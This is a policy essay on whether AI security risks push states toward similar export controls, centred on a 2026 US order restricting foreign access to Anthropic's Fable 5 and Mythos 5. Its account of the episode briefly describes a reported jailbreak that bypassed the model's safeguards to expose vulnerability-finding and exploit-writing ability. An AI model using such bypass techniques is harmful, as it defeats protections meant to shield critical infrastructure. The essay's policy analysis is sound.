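# Do national security risks from AI lead all states to similar controls, whoever builds the systems?

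## The question and the US order that raised it

Governments have long restricted exports of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military or other harmful uses. In 2026 they began to apply the same idea to AI models themselves. On 12 June the United States ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, and in October China proposed export controls on its own advanced AI. Both states have domestic developers, meaning companies or laboratories under their jurisdiction that build advanced models.

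Two rival states turned to similar controls within four months. This suggests a general claim, the convergence thesis, that governments with domestic developers will adopt similar restrictions when they face the same AI risks. If the thesis is right, the American order was an early example of what France, South Korea or any other state with a strong enough laboratory would eventually do. If controls depend instead on a state's industry, rivals and institutions, the order is evidence mainly about the United States in the summer of 2026.

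### How a government can restrict a model

An export control is a legal rule that forbids the transfer of goods, technology or access to foreign persons or places, or requires a license for it. A government can intervene in at least four places to control a frontier model, which is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time.

One is the model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Whoever holds them can run the model without the developer, so a government may forbid the developer to send them abroad or publish them. This is the closest to a classic export control, since sending the file abroad is much like sending a blueprint. The control has to come before the developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run, because nobody can recall the copies afterward. The Biden administration included a control on weights in its AI Diffusion Rule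 of January 2025, and the Trump administration declined to enforce it, as the law firm Mayer Brown recounts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Most customers have hosted access, which means they send requests to the developer's servers through a website, app or programming interface and get answers back without ever receiving the weights. A government can order the developer to refuse some of these customers. Such an order can take effect within hours and be lifted as quickly, but the developer has to know who its customers are, and an internet connection shows only a user's rough location, not their nationality. Hosted access is also hard to fit under older export law. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, took the view that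 remote use of software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred.

A government can also control who works on the model. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even when both parties sit in the same office in San Francisco; lawyers call this a deemed export. For AI laboratories it is more than a technicality. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading US laboratories at up to 70 per cent. (Many of those people will be citizens or lawful residents, whom such a rule does not touch, so a control would lock out a smaller share than that.)

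The remaining place for controls is release, where officials can test a model before launch, ask for a delay, or choose the first users. None of these measures has to depend on nationality. A staged release is not an export control, because it excludes most of a country's own citizens as well as foreigners, though the effect on a would-be user in Berlin may be the same. Developers started the practice themselves. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces it to OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019.

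Until June 2026, the US government mostly controlled the chips that train and run AI models rather than the models themselves. Chip controls limit what a rival can build, but they don't restrict its use of a finished model it can already access.

### From Mythos to the directive of 12 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that it judged too dangerous to release to the public. The model reportedly found security holes in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic gave access to a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic imposed this first restriction without a government order.

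The US government took a mild first step in *Executive Order 14409* (2026), dated 2 June, in which President Trump told agencies to set up a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, decides what level of capability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under it, developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received it, and could choose those partners together with officials.

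The drafters added that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, but this disclaimer covers only that section. In the general provisions, Trump left intact the authority agencies already held by law, including the Commerce Department's authority over export controls.

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, which HSF Kramer describes as essentially Mythos with guardrails for public use. Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking those guardrails before launch. According to the Miami Herald, a person close to the company told reporters that the government had also approved the deployment, but that claim comes only from the company's side.

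Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer Fable 5 or the related model Mythos 5 to a foreign national anywhere, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited his legal powers but gave no reason for the restriction, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

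The order excluded only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell them from Americans among its users at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company later changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on users' nationality and citizenship, which HSF Kramer reads as an effort to be able to comply.

The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, but gave Anthropic only verbal evidence of it, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5,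 could find without a jailbreak. It added that if the government applied this standard to every developer, none could launch a new model.

The administration gave a different account. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities. That complaint is as much about Anthropic's conduct and trustworthiness as about the model's capability. Mayer Brown, drawing on press reports, adds that another US company alerted senior officials, and that its researchers believed the bypass gave access to the model's full ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks on them. If the researchers were right, the danger was far more serious than Anthropic claimed. Outsiders cannot determine which account is correct, because Anthropic had a product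 to defend and the government did not publish its evidence.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that Commerce's directive had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Some observers suspected that Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon explained the choice of target.

### The legal basis, and the retreat

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something that otherwise needs none. Such letters are routine in the chip trade. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that they usually name particular counterparties, often Chinese, and that a public rule often follows. Lutnick's letter shut out every foreign national, which had no precedent.

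He named two sources of authority. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that Act, let BIS require a licence when an item might reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground fits the order badly. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the regulation concerns a defined set of countries, while the order reached Canadians and Britons, and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown grants that the fear of foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on it. The firm also sees two other departures from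 past practice. Commerce treated a model itself as controlled technology, where earlier policy had covered only weights and source code. It also treated hosted access as an export, despite its three advisory opinions to the contrary. Congress was then considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that not everyone agreed BIS already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down.

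Anthropic itself negotiated, and on 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The company could then supply that model to a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with guardrails for the general public, remained unavailable. So the first model to return was the one with fewer guardrails, and it went to users the government had approved. This suggests that officials had come to care more about who used these models than about what the models could do.

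On 30 June Lutnick wrote again, ending the controls after eighteen days. A licence was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of either model (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Lutnick publicly explained that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, Fortune, 2026). He did not say what, if anything, had changed in the model.

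OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, received no such letter. It had shown the government what its next model, GPT-5.6, could do, and at the government's request it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this limited release a short-term step. Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, reported that OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen the model's users. OpenAI knew that Anthropic had just been sanctioned, so it may have felt pressure to agree.

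### Where US controls stand in December 2026

Since the summer, the US government's influence over model releases has rested mostly on unpublished arrangements. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In August, an official told CBS News that the voluntary framework under the June order was complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had still not published it by mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, could not establish which models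 it covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. His title calls the system de facto licensing, although the executive order disclaims licensing. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot show how much choice developers have.

The published rules have moved the other way, towards chips. On 15 November BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers. (The announcement uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as a recent executive order requires of agencies.) The rule took effect on 19 November, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that rents out more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. They also need one, with exceptions,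 for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and with it the control on model weights. Since Commerce had already withdrawn the June directive, no published US export control aimed specifically at a model's weights, or at hosted access to a model, appears to remain. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, but in his reported wording he did not give up the reading of the law under which he had claimed the power to impose it in June. The November rule extends that reading to a related field, remote access to advanced AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations altogether. The House has passed a bill to write remote access into the statute, as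 The Korea Times reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026).

In addition to these rules, the White House has a voluntary accord with six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These milestones cover how a company supervises its own models but do not specify who abroad may use them.

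### What might converge

The claim that any government would have done the same can mean three things. The weakest version, shared perception, is that every state able to judge a frontier model sees the same risks in it. A stronger version, shared action, is that every state with domestic developers ends up restricting them. The strongest, shared form, is that these states restrict the same things, for the same people, by similar means. The convergence thesis needs something close to shared form, though its defenders often have better evidence for shared perception.

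A government may see the danger clearly and still leave its developers alone because they trail the leaders and need foreign customers. It may also restrict a model that it does not much fear, to protect a commercial lead or to have something to bargain with. Similar rules in two countries are therefore weak evidence that the same risk produced them. Establishing the cause requires looking at what officials knew and what else they stood to gain. It is also harder than it looks to establish that two parties perceive the same risk. In June the US government and the company that built Fable 5 looked at what seems to have been the same jailbreak and disagreed about whether it mattered.

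The claim that all states will adopt similar controls also needs a time limit. Without one, anyone can dismiss a counterexample by saying that the state has not restricted its developers *yet*. To be worth testing, the claim has to name a condition, such as a domestic model reaching a given level of cyber capability, after which a restriction should follow within a reasonable period.

"Whoever builds the systems" is also ambiguous, and may refer to the country whose firms build them. Lutnick could write to Anthropic because Anthropic falls under US law, but a similar letter to a laboratory in Hangzhou would have had no effect. A government can restrict domestic use of a dangerous foreign model or try to keep chips from its maker, but it cannot withhold the model from the world. States without developers are mostly subject to other states' decisions, as European politicians complained within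 days of the June order, and they cannot show what they would do with a frontier model of their own until they have one.

"Whoever builds the systems" may also refer to whether private firms or the state do the building. A private developer has lawyers and customers who can contest an order. Anthropic published its objections on the day the letter came, and a customer went to court. A government needs a legal instrument or a credible threat to restrain such a company. A ministry that trained its own model would need neither, because it could keep the model secret, so a lack of export rules in such a country would not show that its government was unconcerned about the technology. The line between private and state developers is also blurred. Graylin and Rosenwasser list state equity stakes among China's levers over its leading AI firms, and RUSI notes that Trump has favoured government stakes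 in American ones.

### Five points of comparison

Controls in different countries can be compared on five points: what the government controls, what triggers the control, whom it excludes, which legal instrument it uses, and what reason it gives. Stated reasons are on record and can be compared, but they need the most care because governments also use them to persuade. RUSI sees the June episode as a case of securitisation, the political process by which an issue comes to be treated as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. A government doing this will speak of security whatever its other motives.

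Three American measures of 2026 show how much can vary inside a single state.

| | Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Staged release of GPT-5.6 (June) | Remote-access rule (November) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the government controls | Transfer and use of two named models | The launch of one model | Advanced chips, and computing power rented from them |
| Trigger | A reported jailbreak, days after launch | A preview of the model's capabilities before launch | Large-scale rental to companies from listed countries, or shipment to six named countries |
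| Who is excluded | All foreign nationals, allies included | Everyone outside a small group of partners, Americans included | Chiefly companies with headquarters in China and other listed countries |
| Legal instrument | Private letter under export-control law | Informal request | Published regulation |
| Stated reason | National security, without details | Security concerns about the model | Stopping evasion of existing chip controls |

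The US government took both June measures in response to much the same worry about cyberattacks, but the measures share no legal instrument. Even so, on 26 June Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 were available on nearly the same terms, only to organisations known to the government. Whether the measures count as one form of control or two depends on which row of the table is used to compare them, and the same will be true of any comparison between the US and China.

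## The case that the same risks produce the same controls

Someone who believes that the same risks lead states to similar controls can accept that the US government improvised in June 2026 and that its measures were inconsistent, because the claim is about the pressure that produced those measures. If a company offered the public a tool for breaking into hospitals and power grids, its government would want a say in who used it, whatever its views on free markets or the company.

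### The argument in premises

Several writers hold parts of this view, but none seems to have said outright that a European government with a developer as advanced as Anthropic would have done what Washington did. The full argument is therefore a reconstruction:

1. Some AI models can help almost anyone attack critical infrastructure or make weapons.
2. The harm does not depend on the developer's nationality.
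3. Every government has to protect its own systems and secrets.
4. A government can restrict only the developers within its reach.
5. So each government with such developers will restrict them.

Researchers can test the first two premises by measuring what models from different developers can do. The fourth is mostly a fact about jurisdiction and can also be checked. The third is an assumption about what governments want, which few people would dispute, and it covers more than defence. The AI policy writer Leicht points out in *Cut Off* that an intelligence agency with a stock of undisclosed software flaws would like to know which ones a new model can find, so that the agency can use those flaws before others fix them.

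These premises give governments a motive and a means to restrict AI, but the conclusion follows only if restriction is the best response available after a government weighs the drawbacks, and if governments recognise this and act on it. That is also an empirical claim, but it is about how states behave, so testing AI models cannot settle it.

### How general the danger is

Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the finder means to repair it or exploit it. A developer therefore cannot sell a model that can find flaws for defenders but not for attackers. TechnoLlama's *Fable and the impending AI Cold War* concludes that "the security case writes itself" for governments that want to restrict a model.

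The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70 per cent of the time, according to the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026). This is good evidence that the model has expert skills, but weaker evidence that "almost anyone" could use them against a defended network. A result for one company's model also cannot show that other companies' models pose the same danger.

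At least two companies seem to have developed models with similar capabilities at about the same time, though the evidence is mostly second-hand. Anthropic's claim that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable 5 was self-interested, but Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later regarded the document behind the alarm as misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) also rates the two models as comparable. In April, within weeks of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos* describes as similarly capable to Mythos.

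Both companies are American. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, told a French commission of inquiry that his company's models or Chinese ones could find the same vulnerabilities, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*. He was urging the French army not to let Mythos scan its code, so he had a commercial reason to play down the American lead. CEPS also cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, in which the best closed model leads the best open one by only 3.3 per cent on the Arena leaderboard. But that leaderboard ranks models by which answers users prefer, and models with similar scores could still differ widely in hacking ability.

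A French or Chinese model with Mythos's skills would still be as dangerous as Mythos, because an attacker could use it to do the same damage to a hospital's network. It remains uncertain whether such a model exists outside the United States.

The evidence on weapons is thinner, because the 2026 episodes were about cyberattacks and the biological case rests more on forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that models could make pathogens easier to design by condensing know-how that specialists now gain through practice, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* If he is right, governments will have a stronger reason to restrict models than they had in June, because a software company can repair a flaw within days of learning about it, but no one can make people immune to a pathogen that quickly.

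### Why rival states might come to act alike

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gives a reason to expect states to grow alike even when their institutions differ. Waltz argued that "competition produces a tendency toward the sameness of the competitors." In his account, no higher authority protects states, so each must look after itself, and one that ignores what works for its rivals risks falling behind. The main contenders therefore copy the military innovations of the most capable state, until their weapons and even their strategies look much the same.

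He had in mind something like a market, where firms that fail to adopt a better method lose ground to those that do. He added that states pick up each other's customs through regular contact. The Bolsheviks came to power in Russia with contempt for ordinary diplomacy, yet in 1922 they sent delegates to negotiate with capitalist governments at Genoa.

João Resende-Santos applied the theory to South American armies in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007). Chile brought in German officers in the 1880s to remake its army. Argentina later hired German instructors too, and Brazil brought in a French mission after the First World War. Resende-Santos argues that the threats each state faced explain when and how much it copied. Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), puts more weight on capacity. In his account, a state adopts an innovation if it can pay for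 it and its armed forces can reorganise around it. Many navies understood what aircraft carriers could do, but few could build and operate a fleet of them. The others had to find alternatives, such as allying with a state that had carriers.

Applied to AI, this work supports a narrower thesis than the one in the premises. In Waltz's theory, the pressure comes from rivals and does not depend on the technology being dangerous. China would have reason to copy an American control that seemed to make America stronger, even if no Chinese official worried about jailbreaks. France and South Korea, which have American protection, would feel less of this pressure. Waltz also insisted that he was explaining broad tendencies and could not predict a particular government's policies.

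Restricting one's own companies also differs from building an army. Waltz's mechanism can push states toward such restrictions or away from them, depending on what turns out to work. If one state holds its best models back and gains a military lead by doing so, competition will push others to do the same. If a rival that goes on selling gains customers and influence instead, competition will push states away from controls. So far the June directive is a poor candidate for imitation because it was short-lived. A government looking for an American practice to copy would more likely choose early official access to new models, which has lasted longer.

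### Writers who expect state control to grow

The argument that shared security concerns produce shared regulation predates Mythos. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observed that in little more than a year frontier regulation had become government policy in the United States, China, the EU and the UK. He attributed this to "profound national security concerns", especially the fear that coming systems would help malicious actors make cyberweapons and even biological weapons.

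Belfield saw governments adopting a common form of control as well as sharing a motive, because several had tied closer scrutiny to the amount of computation used to train a model. He cited the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110, the EU's AI Act, the work of the UK's institute and a draft Chinese AI law. Governments would rather regulate capabilities directly, but they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. They can measure computation in advance, and he saw 10<sup>26</sup> operations emerging as the standard. He also suggested that developers that now had to notify the government of a large training run might later need its approval, and that regulators that now received test results might later decide whether a model could be released.

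The common form has not held up well. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, four months after Belfield wrote, though nothing suggests that the risks had shrunk. The EU's Act presumes systemic risk at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the figure Belfield called the standard. Belfield also relied on more than the danger itself to bring states into line. He expected existing institutions to generate pressure to close loopholes and stop free-riders, and he proposed an international agency to harmonise national rules and an agreement to deny advanced chips to states without certified regulation. Governments would not need so large an inducement if they were sure to adopt the same rules unprompted.

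Other writers forecast "soft nationalisation", in which a state gains increasing control over a laboratory's models, customers and releases without owning it. The idea predates the 2026 disputes. *Control Plane* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who said in a June 2024 podcast that the US national security state would be "intimately involved" once AI had vastly superhuman capabilities.

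The Cairo Review describes the American path in stages. Officials first ask for reports, tests and disclosure of large computing clusters so they can see what laboratories are doing. Then they attach conditions to training runs, releases and customers. Later they draw the laboratories into classified work and direct part of their capacity. Formal seizure becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs. The June directive would fall in the middle of this sequence. The article argues that Anthropic, by withholding Mythos from general sale, had already conceded that some capabilities are too consequential to treat as ordinary products.

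The article also lists what might move each government towards harsher measures, and the two lists overlap substantially. Washington's possible triggers are a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Beijing's are a serious safety or political incident, loss of control over where laboratories get their computing power, an indispensable laboratory that resists guidance, a military or sanctions crisis, and an American breakthrough. According to the article, Beijing's likely first responses include limits on overseas access to models, which fits the export controls China proposed in October.

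This supports the thesis, but the same article qualifies it. It describes "the same structural problems under different institutional conditions" and therefore predicts different methods. Beijing already has party channels, registration rules and control over much of the country's computing power, so it has less need for a sudden order, while Washington is building its powers under pressure. According to the article, each government also treats the other's ties to its laboratories as preparation for conflict and draws its own laboratories closer in response. If so, some of the growth in control comes from mutual suspicion, as Waltz would expect, and would continue even if the models proved less dangerous than officials feared.

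Leicht describes how a restriction that starts as a response to a real danger can expand beyond it. A developer holds back a risky model so that defenders can repair their systems first. Officials notice that this serves the national interest and turn the company's choice into a general rule. They then find that the rule gives them leverage over other countries. Leicht expects that an administration that already mixes trade, intelligence and technology in its negotiations will eventually use access to models in the same way. He is writing about the United States, but the early steps could happen in any country with a leading developer. The last step, however, depends on what the government wants from other countries, so two governments that started from the same danger could end up with quite different restrictions.

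### What a second supplier would change

If the thesis is right, it poses a problem for sovereign AI, meaning AI models and computing capacity that a state controls and no foreign government can switch off. French politicians responded to the June directive by calling for independence from American suppliers, and Jordan Bardella, a likely presidential contender, urged support for Mistral. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) reports that the European Commission, in its July action plan on cybersecurity and AI, called for the EU to develop its own frontier models and prepared for the possibility that "a third-country authority" withdraws access.

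A French frontier model would protect France from American cut-offs, but Canada or Japan would then be exposed to French cut-offs as well as American ones. If the premises are right, the French government would face the same pressure to restrict a dangerous model as the US government did, and foreigners would be the easiest users to exclude. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the American order a further step towards making such cut-offs normal, and if they become normal, France could use them too.

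How much a second supplier helps depends on why governments cut access. Suppose the American and French governments each have a one-in-ten chance of cutting off foreign customers in a given year. A customer who can switch between an American and a French model loses both only if both governments act. If they decide independently, the chance of that is one in a hundred. If both are responding to the same danger, the chance can be as high as one in ten, and the French supplier then adds almost no protection. A second supplier therefore helps least if the convergence thesis is right. It helps far more if governments cut access because of quarrels with particular customers, since Washington and Paris are unlikely to quarrel with the same customer at the same time.

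An American model running in a French data centre can operate only while both governments allow it. If each government independently has the same 1 in 10 chance of cutting it off in a given year, the chance of losing it that year is 19 in 100, nearly double the risk of depending on one government.

Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, nonetheless wants allied countries to host more of the American laboratories' work. He accepts that a government can turn off a data centre wherever it stands, and that hosts can sometimes "cut off others' access". He sees this as part of the attraction, because a developer or foreign government would think harder before cutting off a country that could threaten to shut down a tenth of the world's capacity for running models. Ginis, Algaba and Verbeken, in *Sovereignty is not European chatbot*, also prefer mutual dependence to building a European rival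 to Mythos, which they consider impossible. They propose guaranteed access, models running on European soil, joint safety testing and emergency procedures that do not suddenly exclude allies. These arrangements rely on making a cut-off harmful to whoever imposes it. They would work better against a government that is bargaining than against one that believes it faces an attack.

### From the same danger to the same remedy

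Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, comes closest to saying that Europe would have done the same. He describes the June order as, in substance, an act of AI-safety enforcement of the kind Europe itself has championed. He writes that if European authorities had received a credible warning that a bypass exposed serious cyber capability, "they too would have come under pressure to act", though that is not a prediction of what they would have done. He limits the comparison to the safety reasoning and rejects the secrecy, the 90-minute deadline, the failure to consult or notify allies, and the division of users by nationality.

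His account of the American law shows why the remedy might have differed. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans. They had few ways to compel this. The president's emergency economic powers require a threat that originates largely abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to directing production than to stopping it, and no agency can recall AI software the way a regulator might recall a drug. Export control was the strongest tool available, and it is designed to treat foreigners differently from Americans. Grimm, in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, reads the episode the same way and expects more narrowly targeted restrictions as American rules mature. If they are right, the order's most controversial feature, its different treatment of foreigners, came from the available law and had little to do with the danger.

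European officials would have worked under different laws. Tech Policy Press notes that EU law requires checks before sale for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring, but not for general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that would include Mythos. The AI Act does allow the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and a withdrawal from the EU market would affect users there regardless of nationality. The EU's export rules for dual-use technology apply to transfers out of its customs territory, so they generally depend on location. An order under those rules might have left an American engineer in Paris with access while cutting off a French citizen in Montreal, the reverse of what a nationality rule would do.

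The American record alone also weakens the claim that the same risks produce the same controls. AI Frontiers points out that GPT-5.5 remained free of export controls while Fable 5 was under them. If the two models were as similar as several observers believed, the same government faced the same danger from two companies and controlled only one of them. A defender of the thesis could reply that officials believed the danger was specific to Fable 5 when they acted. That is plausible, but it makes the controls depend on what officials had heard at the time. Citing the modest jailbreak that Anthropic described, TechnoLlama argues that the standard of evidence falls once people start to think of AI as a potential weapon. Governments that fear the same thing may still differ in how much proof they require.

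Even a government convinced of the danger has reason to hesitate to restrict access, because defenders need the same model that attackers want. Within a week of the order, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts called for its removal in an open letter, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The order stopped European banks and hospitals from using the models to find holes in their own systems. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued instead that Europe was better off without these models, according to AI Frontiers. She also wrote that the United States was right to take its security concerns seriously, as Techstrong IT's *Sovereignty Backlash Follows US Calls to Block Mythos Access in Europe* reports. Salla and the experts all took the cyber risk seriously, but they disagreed about whether less access or more would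 reduce it.

Developers and governments have remedies besides cutting access. The German Marshall Fund reports that before re-releasing Fable 5, Anthropic hardened the model and added classifiers, automated filters that block attempts to get around its safeguards. Leicht proposes that governments harden likely targets to reduce the need to restrict models.

A further difficulty is that the premises themselves imply that the more general the danger, the less a government achieves by restricting its own developers. Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". Economists call this a weakest-link problem. In a simple version, each government chooses how strictly to control its developers, and everyone's safety is set by the strictness of the most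 lenient government. No government has a reason to exceed the lowest level, because stricter controls would add to its burden without making it safer. If safety is worth more than the burden of the controls, no government gains by dropping below a level that all the others keep, either. Any common level is therefore stable, so the same danger would lead governments to behave alike, but they could all settle on having no controls.

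Gleave's remark is too strict in one respect. A government that holds back the most capable model for a few weeks gives defenders time to fix the flaws the model can find, even if a foreign laboratory catches up later in the year. This is the best security reason for acting alone, but it supports a short delay rather than a lasting ban on foreigners. It also applies only while the country's own developer is ahead, because holding back a model that trails foreign ones gives defenders no head start.

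## The case that controls follow a state's market and strategic position

A government gains little security by holding back a model that trails foreign ones, so its reasons for imposing controls depend partly on how its developers compare with those abroad. A state with the best models can deny rivals something they lack. A state whose developers are a few months behind can attract the leader's customers by keeping its own models open. A state without developers has nothing to withhold and mostly wants access to models built elsewhere. All three governments could accept the same report on cyberattacks and still want different rules. On this view, the June directive reflected the American lead, and a government without such a lead would have had less reason to issue it.

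### Hubs and the states that control them

The main theory behind this view comes from political science and predates frontier AI. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) dispute an older liberal view that globalisation spreads power and makes states depend on each other fairly evenly. Businesses tend to join whichever network already has the most members, which makes it more attractive to others, so most traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. These hubs last because a member that leaves on its own loses contact with everyone who stays.

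States can gain the power to cut others off from a widely used system without anyone planning it. In the 1970s a New York bank built a system for sending payment instructions between banks. Its American competitors and a number of European banks worried about depending on it, so they set up a cooperative called SWIFT. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used SWIFT, and the United States and its allies could, if they agreed, shut a country's banks out of it.

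A state with authority over a hub can collect information from whatever passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. It can also deny others use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020) defines the general condition in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* as one in which an actor can use its place in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage over others".

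A state that controls a hub can exploit it only if it also has suitable laws and agencies. Farrell and Newman illustrate this by comparing finance with the internet. The United States could both monitor and block financial messages, provided its allies agreed. Its intelligence agencies and surveillance laws also let it collect information from the internet on a huge scale, but it had no institution that could make American internet companies cut other states off. Several administrations also thought that open networks served American interests better.

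In June 2026 Lutnick had jurisdiction over Anthropic and an export-control law that he could stretch to cover hosted access, so both conditions were roughly met. The summer's arrangements also had a panopticon effect, letting officials see who was using a model, since OpenAI gave them the names of the first users of GPT-5.6.

Frontier models fit the theory less well in another respect. SWIFT is hard to leave because thousands of banks would have to leave together, but a company that uses an Anthropic model to check its code can move to another supplier without asking anyone else to move. Farrell and Newman treat this sort of reliance as a separate source of power, bilateral dependence, which is strong only while the customer lacks a substitute. They also say that a state will find it hard to weaponise a market such as oil, where buyers have many sellers to choose from. Whether access to a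 frontier model resembles access to SWIFT or to oil depends on how good the foreign substitutes are. (A foreign substitute is a model available from another country that can do much of what a restricted model does.)

### An illustrative model

A simple formula makes the reasoning easier to follow. It is illustrative, and the numbers below are made up.

Net value of restricting = R(1 − s) − C

A restriction would avoid harm R if no foreign substitute existed, but substitutes would allow a share s of that harm anyway. The restricting state also loses C in sales, influence and talent. The restriction is worthwhile when the harm it still avoids, R(1 − s), is greater than C, which happens when s is below 1 − C/R. With R = 100 and C = 50, the break-even point is s = 0.5.

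| Situation | s | Harm avoided, R(1 − s) | C | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign substitutes are poor | 0.2 | 80 | 50 | +30 |
| Foreign substitutes are nearly as good | 0.9 | 10 | 50 | −40 |
| Substitutes were nearly as good until a rival state restricted its own models | 0.3 | 70 | 50 | +20 |

If two governments face the same danger, R, and their officials agree completely about what the model can do, only the one facing poor substitutes should restrict it. This is the main disagreement with the convergence thesis, in which R is decisive.

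However, R can differ between states, because a government counts mainly the harm done to its own people. If criminals use a Chinese open-weight model against American hospitals, Washington would count all of the harm and Beijing little of it. States can therefore perceive the same risk and still have very different values of R.

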